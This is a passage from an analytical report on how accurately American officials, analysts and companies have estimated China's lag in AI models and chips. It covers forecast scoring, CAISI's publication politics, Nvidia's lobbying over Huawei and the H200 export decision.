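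Some people who follow the subject closely also overcorrected, though by less. Before K3 had a score on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 collected three guesses: 156–157, 157–158 and 158–159. The preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. All three guesses were too high, though the errors were small and mostly within the margin of uncertainty. Eight points on this index had recently corresponded to about four months of progress, so the errors ranged from about one week to nearly two months.

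The trend line through earlier Chinese models was a better guide to K3's performance than the old consensus or the first headlines. According to thezvi, K3's preliminary score was exactly on that line. The academic Ethan Mollick also thought K3 was roughly where one would expect. The release surprised people mainly because many were relying on a three-month-old estimate.

### Releases that fell short

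Chinese releases that clearly disappointed forecasters are harder to find. V4 Pro is one candidate, since CAISI found it further behind than DeepSeek's own results implied. Another is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, which NIST called "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1". There is no dated public forecast that either model would do better, so it isn't clear that anyone had overestimated them.

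Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate, made a week before K2 Thinking was released, that open-weight models were around three months behind on average. This may have understated the gap. Epoch AI later calculated that the best Chinese models had always been at least four months behind since 2023, although the earlier figure also covers American open-weight models.

The clearest overestimate is Dborin's forecast that an open model would catch up on 3 December 2026. No release showed that the forecast was wrong, and the error is easy to see only because Raschka happened to publish a calculation for the same day.

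### Why overestimates stay hidden

If a government underestimates a rival, the rival's next release may expose the mistake in a day. An overestimate is harder to notice, because when the expected model doesn't appear, analysts can tell themselves that it is late or secret. A company may also delay a disappointing model or release it quietly, but it has good reason to publicize an excellent one.

Suppose analysts make 100 wrong estimates, half too low and half too high, and 90% of the underestimates but only 20% of the overestimates are later discovered.

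| | Wrong estimates | Come to light | Stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Overestimates | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Observers see 45 underestimates and 10 overestimates. They conclude that analysts underestimate the rival 82% of the time, although the errors are evenly balanced.

With these invented rates, the observed ratio of underestimates to overestimates is the true ratio multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The record would look balanced only if 82% of the errors were overestimates. Even if analysts had no bias, two known errors picked at random would both be underestimates 67% of the time. R1 and K3 together are therefore very weak evidence that Americans tend to underestimate China.

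People also remember the releases that surprised them and forget the others. thezvi lists ten events between R1 and K3 that might have become another "DeepSeek moment", including K2 Thinking, V4 and GLM-5.2, and judges that none fundamentally changed the situation. One of the ten, GPT-5, was American, and thezvi counts it "in reverse", presumably because it made American progress look slower. So a release can expose an overestimate if people were waiting for that model.

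The rates also depend on how openly the rival publishes. Because testers could use K3, evidence against claims that it had caught up appeared within a week. Outsiders could not have checked the same claims about an internal model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, underestimates would stay hidden too, and the record of known errors would look more balanced even though the estimates had not improved.

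Checking estimates only on release days, when a follower's lag is smallest, also makes analysts appear to underestimate rivals more than they do. The rival in the earlier example, whose lag grows from two months to six between releases, is four months behind on average. An analyst who always estimates four months is right on average, but seems to have underestimated the rival at every release, when the lag is only two months. Just before each release, the same analyst is overestimating the rival by two months, but no event prompts a check.

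### Scoring estimates fairly

Scoring estimates fairly would require a complete list of them, recorded before anyone knew the answers and including those that no release ever tested. The scorer would check them on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, and record the direction and size of each error. If analysts give ranges, the scorer can also check whether their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time.

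Each estimate would also have to specify whether it covers open-weight models or all Chinese models, hacking or general ability, and released or internal models. Even "the gap" has two meanings, as scaling01 explains, so two officials could give different figures and both be right. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. At K3's release, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement.

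That forecast is easy to score wrongly. It was for scores on Epoch AI's index, and its projected date was 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, and it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 had rated an earlier version, Fable 5, about level with Mythos Preview. Together these results suggest that the forecast underestimated China by months, but Chinese models do better on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch AI's. Only K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index could show whether the forecast was wrong.

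A fair score also needs many cases. A standard statistical test would need about 20 independent estimates to have a good chance of detecting bias in an agency that underestimated its rival 80% of the time, and nearly 200 if it did so 60% of the time. R1, K3 and the events on thezvi's list make only 12 cases, and few of them came with a dated estimate. Intelligence agencies could do better with their own classified estimates, which they can score whether or not a release makes the news. Mythos Preview may have been as good a test of Chinese estimates of American AI as K3 was of American estimates of Chinese AI, but outsiders do not know what Beijing had expected.

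## Official assessments and who controls them

American officials often say the United States is ahead of China in AI without saying by how much, so outsiders can't check their statements against later evidence. In 2026 the White House also made some of the government's test results harder to see.

### What American officials have said

The US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified threat assessment every year. According to ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI's standards define "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95%, but here the phrase applies to China's aims. On capabilities, the agencies called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. The technology section gives no estimate of China's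 lag in language models and does not mention DeepSeek, which had released R1 in January 2025.

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the next assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, a description that would fit whether China were one month or three years behind. In the same speech she said that more than 3,000 missiles could threaten the United States and forecast more than 16,000 by 2035, so the agencies do publish figures for some weapons. They may have a classified figure for AI, or they may not trust any single figure.

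David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, gave a more specific estimate shortly after R1 came out. He said R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, then about four months old, and put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. OpenAI had already told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, The Washington Times reported. By Sacks's comparison, R1 fell within that range. Officials who were surprised by R1 may not have believed OpenAI, or may not have counted a Chinese company among its competitors.

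Sacks repeated the figure that June (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then explained that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). A year later Sacks, who had by then left the post, said the lead was "only six to nine months" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

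President Donald Trump has repeatedly claimed a large lead over China in AI without giving a figure. In January 2026 he said three times in nine days that America led by "a lot" or "a tremendous amount". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated the claim half true because experts put the lead at only a few months. On 27 July, eleven days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Trump said the country was leading "substantially" (*US Ahead of China in AI*, 2026). By August he was again saying "by a lot" (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). The Commerce Department also maintained after K3's release that the United States led, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *China blows past America on AI* (2026).

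On 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, put America's lead in AI at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, a White House aide in Trump's first term, agreed at the same event that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

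| Date | Speaker | American lead | Independent measure near that date | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | About 8 months (thezvi), or briefly none (Stanford) | Depends on the measure |
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | 7 months on average since 2023, and never under 4 (Epoch AI) | Probably overestimated China |
| January 2026 | Trump | "By a lot" | At least 8 months (Epoch AI) | No figure to score |
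| March 2026 | Gabbard | None given | 2.7% in a ranking (Stanford) | No figure to score |
| June 2026 | Sacks | 6–9 months | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule (Epoch AI) | Probably underestimated China |
| July 2026 | Trump | "Substantially" | 1–6 months for K3 (various) | No figure to score |
| October 2026 | Sullivan | About 6 months | About 5½ months (Raschka's method) | Close |

Stanford's figures come from its AI Index, which Futurism quotes. Epoch AI's figure of eight months for January 2026 is a minimum, because no Chinese model had overtaken the eight-month-old o3 by the end of 2025. It is longer than the seven-month average that Tuquero used and the six months that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave that January. Whether eight months is "a lot" is a matter of opinion.

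Sullivan's estimate was accurate but soon went out of date. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. Assuming no better Chinese model had appeared, the lag on that index had grown to 165 days, or about five and a half months, by 5 October. Eighteen days later Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online and the lag fell to 52 days. Sullivan may have been repeating the usual estimate, since *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) had reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.

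Sullivan's chip figures are harder to interpret. He said that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. McGuire's calculations also put China at about 4% of Nvidia in 2025, but in total processing performance. By number of chips, Huawei alone would be at 18%. The 40% looks high next to ChinaTalk's estimate that China has a seventh of the world's AI compute, though the two may be shares of different totals.

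These statements don't lean consistently in one direction. Only four give a figure, and three of those are from Sacks. Between June 2025 and June 2026, his estimate of the lead grew by three months, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that the real gap shrank. He may have adopted CAISI's figure of eight months, then the government's latest. Both times he was arguing against regulation, and any short lead would have supported his argument.

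Older estimates may have been much further off. When Washington first restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, some experts thought American technology was three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The longest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. If those experts meant models, they badly underestimated China, but they may have meant chips.

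### Who makes the assessments

The intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages and human sources, but the public sees only summaries of their conclusions. CAISI tests released models and has published scores that others can dispute. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to hold results back.

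CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI). NIST's page on CAISSI lists duties that include assessing American and adversary systems and "the state of international SI competition". CAISSI is also supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The unit that measures the gap between the two countries therefore has an official duty to promote one of them. This is a good reason to want someone else to check its scores, though it doesn't make them wrong.

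The unit is also small and has little legal protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. Congress had not written the unit's responsibilities into law, so an administration could change them at will. Some lawmakers wanted a bill that would have written them into law and raised the unit's funding to $20 million.

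Even accurate measurements by CAISI may have little effect if the people making the decisions don't rely on them. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the administration blocked them, but that the outcome depended on a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House staff, Sacks and several business leaders.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer considers it more influential within its own government. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the institute published tests of only American models until 2026, and K3, which it tested jointly with CAISI, was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the institute.

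### Published tests and classified estimates

When CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind, it published the individual scores, so people outside the government could argue about how much each test should count. They couldn't have done so if CAISI had released only the eight-month figure.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order gives this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

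Classified tests have advantages. The NSA knows more about hacking than a small civilian office does, and developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't check the results. If the agencies' estimates have been three months too long since 2025, the public can't tell, and releasing the documents later would help only if they contained dated figures.

### Political pressure on publication

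In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department describes delays that go back to R1. By this account, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. This is one person's account, but the delay would have mattered because many people were overestimating R1 at the time. A government test might have corrected them, as the joint British and American test of K3 did within a week of that model's release.

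In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department did not tell CyberScoop why Fall left, but said the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would fill in.

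Between those two departures, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They reportedly did so because they feared that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

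The security argument is reasonable for a report that shows how to misuse a model or bypass its safeguards. It is weaker for a table of scores, though Beijing can learn even from a table which American models are strongest and how well Washington understands Chinese ones. CAISI could have withheld the sensitive details and published the rest.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 30 June to praise CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and ask that it be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain about CAISI's lack of a leader and about reports that it no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026),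 cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall, and describes Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind".

According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the intelligence agencies' public 2026 threat assessment gave AI far more space than earlier editions but left out any meaningful discussion of its use in disinformation, which the 2024 edition had covered.

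Evaluations of Chinese models continued after the June order. NIST lists six since R1, and three of them, on GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3, came out after the order. The GLM-5.2 evaluation even included scores for Mythos Preview. Perhaps the order applied mainly to separate reviews of American models, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported that critics feared the unit would soften its warnings to suit the technology industry. The claim that it had stopped publishing seems too broad, since NIST's list also includes new draft guidance on testing. But the list has no evaluation of K3.1 Pro, so the public has to rely on private measurements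 of it.

Selective publication can bias the public record even if every test is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests six Chinese models and finds them 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 months behind, an average of 6.5. If officials withhold the two results below six months because they are embarrassing, the published average rises to 7.5, and readers underestimate China by a month. Officials who wanted to alarm Congress could withhold the longest lags. There is no direct evidence that anyone has selected results this way, but outsiders can't rule it out when officials decide case by case what to release.

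The official who oversees US intelligence estimates now also helps make AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's senior commission on AI. In October Trump also named him one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). After Cairncross left in November, Clayton was to run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a successor (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). ODNI's own standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, and analysts may find that harder to achieve when their director helps make the policy.

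### Chinese views of American AI

There is very little evidence about Chinese views. It consists of a few remarks by companies with products to sell, some press commentary and foreign analysts' readings of Chinese policy. None of it is an official Chinese estimate. Chinese agencies and universities write a great deal about technology in Chinese, and a proper survey of that work could change this assessment.

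Chinese developers do assess American models when they compare them with their own. DeepSeek and Z.ai published comparisons that made the American lead look much shorter than CAISI's tests did. If CAISI was right, an official in Beijing who trusted those comparisons would underestimate the lead. But the official would also know that companies tend to present their own models favorably, and Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the best American models.

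Jie Tang of Z.ai made a bolder prediction, probably based only on published results, that China would match Mythos by the end of 2026. He may be right about general ability, given K3.1 Pro's scores, but no public test has shown a Chinese model matching Mythos in hacking, the ability that had alarmed governments. The nickname "reverse DeepSeek" suggests that Mythos's strength surprised some people in China, but it doesn't show what they had expected.

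Beijing may also care less than Washington about having the most advanced AI. Chan (2026), an analyst at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and do not aim for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Officials with that goal might compare the two countries by how many factories and hospitals use AI, and so worry less about a six-month lag in the best models. This is an American's interpretation, and Chinese security agencies may see things differently.

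Chinese analysts depend on what Americans publish about closed models. American developers release extensive documentation, according to Just Security, and government testers add some outside measurements. CAISI's July report gave analysts in Beijing a hacking score for Mythos Preview, a model they could not test themselves. If CAISI stops publishing such scores, those analysts will have to rely more on developers' claims and on what Chinese spies can find.

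## Company lobbying and government assessments of Chinese AI

American officials also depend on what companies tell them, because companies hold much of the evidence about Chinese AI. Nvidia knows which Chinese firms order its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic can see who is querying their models. The government has few people who can check their claims. CAISI's funding for 2026 was about $15 million, while Nvidia ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Sources told CBS that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

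Some officials also come from the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that before they advised President Trump, Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They probably understand the technology better than most civil servants, but they may also share their former colleagues' view of China.

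### Who gains from which picture of China

A company that sells chips gains if Chinese chips look competitive, because export controls then seem pointless. Model developers can gain if China looks close behind, because safety rules then seem optional and subsidies urgent. They can also gain if America seems to have a lead that depends on chips, because that strengthens the case for tighter controls, which also hold back foreign competitors.

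Most of the examples below come from Transformer, the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of large technology companies) and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China.

| Group | Helpful picture of China | What the group wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Huawei's chips are competitive | Permission to sell in China | A 2025 report to the government |
| OpenAI | China is close and determined to win | Fewer state laws, more data centres, looser copyright rules | A 2025 submission that mentions China more than 30 times |
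| Anthropic | China is short of chips and gets by on smuggling and distillation | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | *2028* |
| Meta | China gains if America restricts its own companies | No antitrust break-up, no export controls on open weights | Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 notes for Congress: "break up strengthens Chinese companies" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Regulation hands China the lead | Light rules for start-ups | A website against SB 1047, a Californian safety bill |
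| Palantir and Scale AI | China is outspending America | Larger military AI budgets | Testimony to a House subcommittee |

These companies may all believe what they say, but some of their claims are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Yet Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, by Transformer's figures, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total. Wang may have meant government spending, or spending as a share of the military budget.

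Anthropic's figures are better, but the company also chose them to fit its argument. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures cover only Huawei's output, and Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Anthropic discusses smuggling and renting at length, and says that closing those loopholes and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This forecast supports the policy Anthropic wants and is the hardest part of the paper for outsiders to test. K3.1 Pro is strong despite Anthropic's new defences, which suggests that distillation may matter less than the paper implies.

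Think tanks are harder to classify, since their interests depend partly on their funders. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping President Biden's chip controls, CSET and RAND. The foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. It is Transformer's main funder too, as the article discloses. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt chairs another think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Its other founding leader was Ylli Bajraktari, who called the race "neck and neck" in October 2026. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding to please a funder, but an official who hears the same view from several think tanks should check whether they share a funder.

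### Nvidia's report on Huawei

In 2025 Nvidia gave the Trump administration a report arguing for selling advanced chips to China. According to The Wire China, which obtained a copy, Nvidia estimated that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell one million in 2025. It projected that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, would have made more than 700,000 of the Ascend 910C by the end of 2026 and would be making 50,000 a month. By 2027 SMIC would be producing several million of the weaker 910B. Nvidia also cited a Reuters report that Huawei had stockpiled two to three million chips made by Taiwan's TSMC.

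Nvidia concluded from this that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It warned that Huawei's sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, but gave no date and left out the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but its count was much closer than the Commerce Department's to the roughly 812,000 shipments that IDC later counted for 2025. Nvidia's figure was about 23% too high, while the department's figure of 200,000 was 75% too low.

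However, the conclusion does not follow from the count. By McGuire's figures, a million Huawei chips would have had less than 7% of the total processing power of the chips Nvidia made in 2025. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs across 2025 and 2026. Huawei's stockpile would be at most 5% of that, or about half that share if Reuters was counting single dies, since each 910C needs two. Heim also asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips in China.

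Nvidia took its estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SemiAnalysis and financial firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no modelling of its own. This makes the figures easier to check. But an official who read SemiAnalysis and then found a similar number in Nvidia's report might think two analysts had reached it independently.

Nvidia's defence includes arguments besides the chip count. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that if Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, they will improve those chips and may later sell the chips and software together abroad. A spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already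 run well on Chinese hardware, and that national security takes priority over sales wherever the two conflict. Heim, who disputes Nvidia's figures, agrees that there are good arguments against export controls but complains that Nvidia used confusing technical claims instead.

Huang also said that the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). He was presumably talking about new sales at that moment, since IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China over the whole of 2025.

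### The finding on CloudMatrix

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds through a tariff, and Intel and AMD could sell similar chips. The H200 was one generation old but still more powerful than any Chinese chip on the market, according to a Bernstein report cited in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei*. McGuire calculated that it had nine times the processing power American export rules normally allowed.

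The next day, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported the reasoning behind the decision, citing one anonymous person familiar with it. Officials had considered options ranging from selling no chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. They settled on the H200 because it would keep American customers about 18 months ahead and draw Chinese developers towards American technology. They judged the security risk to be low because Huawei already had a comparable system, the CloudMatrix 384, which they found performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. They also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

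CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Huawei chips, while the NVL72 links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwells, its best chips at the time. If the two systems perform equally well, each Huawei chip does about 19% as much as a Blackwell. If Huawei did make three million 910Cs in 2026 and put them all into such systems, it would have about 7,800 systems, which at that ratio would match about 560,000 Blackwells. That is an eighth of the number of chips Nvidia made in 2025, though not all of those were Blackwells.

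So even if the White House was right about CloudMatrix and Huawei's output, Huawei would still have been far behind. Officials can learn whether a Chinese company can build a powerful machine by comparing single systems, but the risk in selling H200s depends more on how many such machines Chinese developers can get. If developers don't have enough, every H200 adds to what they can do.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made this argument in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December. He accepted that CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. He also cited a finding by the research firm TechInsights that the 910C's key components came from Taiwan and South Korea. Without them, he wrote, China might be unable to make the chip in quantity, "or even at all". He also argued that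 Huawei's next design, the 910D, which SMIC was to make, was a step backward.

Moolenaar was also arguing for a policy, and chose his evidence to support it. He put America's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, a figure from the very incomplete dataset by Pilz and colleagues. He complained that Huawei was presenting the 910C as a genuine rival to Nvidia's chips, but in the Reuters story he cited, Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Still, his central point about total computing power agrees with every independent estimate. He asked the department for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the decision. The public still knows of the finding mainly through Bloomberg's one source.

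### China turns the chips down

Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks said that China had worked out the American strategy. Citing news reports, he said, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Huang had said the week before that he did not know whether Beijing would accept them. He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, and Beijing was preparing incentives of up to $70 billion for its own chipmakers, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

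Washington approved sales in January 2026, but Beijing restricted purchases, and by early March Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the chips (Semafor, *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Huang said that orders had come in and production was restarting (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

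China eventually let in some of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first shipments. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would have been less than a fifth of Huang's $50 billion. On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, his interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips. The day before, the United States had issued rules barring advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

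Beijing might well refuse better chips to protect its own industry, so its refusal doesn't prove that Nvidia was right and that Huawei's chips were good enough. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on superior American ones. Chinese developers, however, seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips all along. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

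The refusal does count against one part of the White House's reasoning. Officials had expected H200 sales to draw Chinese developers towards American technology, and had apparently given too little weight to Beijing's ability to refuse. They misjudged Beijing's intentions, and a more accurate count of Huawei's chips would not have prevented that mistake.

### The claim that China is racing

Other companies have made claims about China's aims. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's summary of the article.

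China published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed to make it a world leader by 2030, but such a plan is very different from a crash programme. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and other specialists interviewed by Transformer see little sign of a crash programme even now. China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and Beijing has not gathered the country's chips into one project. A secret programme could exist without either sign, but the official who heard the claim evidently was not convinced.

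The best record of what companies ask for is the comments the White House invited on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. It received 10,068. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to sort all of them. The model discarded 485 as unserious, vague or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from a group the researchers called civil society, which included individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology.

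The model gave most comments two labels from a list of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". In a trial, a second model agreed with its choice of outlook about 85% of the time. Nearly all the companies wanted America to lead but disagreed about how. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly pressed for speed and less regulation, while IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust and voluntary standards more. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing of models for national security risks, along with strict chip controls.

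These results show what companies want, but provide little evidence of whether they described China accurately. The model's instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase and classed most talk of a global AI race as hawkish. A company could therefore get either label for mentioning China, whether it claimed China was one month behind or three years behind. Nvidia, the company whose claims mattered most for the H200, is not among the 16 large firms in the study.

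According to Transformer's summary of a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, the industry has used the race with China as a lobbying argument since 2017. Facebook used it to oppose privacy rules in 2018, defence companies to seek larger budgets, and investors to oppose SB 1047 in 2024. AI Now documents similar arguments against antitrust laws. In 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that those laws would help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

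The summary makes a good case that the argument is useful to many companies whether or not it is true, since they have used it to support quite different policies. It gives weaker support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that a race between the two countries for a decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction". Most of the evidence concerns Beijing's aims. Test results suggest that Chinese companies are a few months behind the American frontier, which is possible even if their government cares more about factories and hospitals.

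Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a close race with China is as good an argument for regulation as against it. Abiri cites one comparison in which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it. On this view, officials can accept a company's account of China and still reject its advice.

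### Did lobbying change the assessment?

A company may persuade officials that Huawei is strong, and the officials may then allow exports. Or officials may decide to allow exports for other reasons and then look for an assessment that supports the decision. Both cases end with the same policy and the same assessment.

To tell whether lobbying or new evidence changed an estimate, one would need two dated estimates of the same thing by the same office, from before and after the company's approach. To show the company's influence, the later estimate should contain something that could only have come from the company, such as a mistake nobody else had made. It would also help to know whether analysts who never saw the company's material changed their minds at the same time. If they did, new evidence is the more likely cause.

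The H200 case comes closest to meeting these conditions but still falls well short. The official figure reportedly rose from 200,000 chips to a few million between June and December 2025, but the first figure was for 2025 and the second for 2026, and they may come from different offices.

The December figure also doesn't match Nvidia's. At 50,000 a month, SMIC would make 600,000 910Cs a year, several times fewer than "a few million". Officials may have added the TSMC stockpile and counted every die as a finished chip, which would give roughly that number. They could equally have used Patel and colleagues' forecast of more than five million if memory were no constraint. They could also have learned about CloudMatrix without Nvidia, because SemiAnalysis had published a comparison with Nvidia's system in April 2025.

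In September, Patel and colleagues published a figure four times as high as the officials' June estimate. That gave officials good reason to raise their estimate even if they had never spoken to Nvidia.

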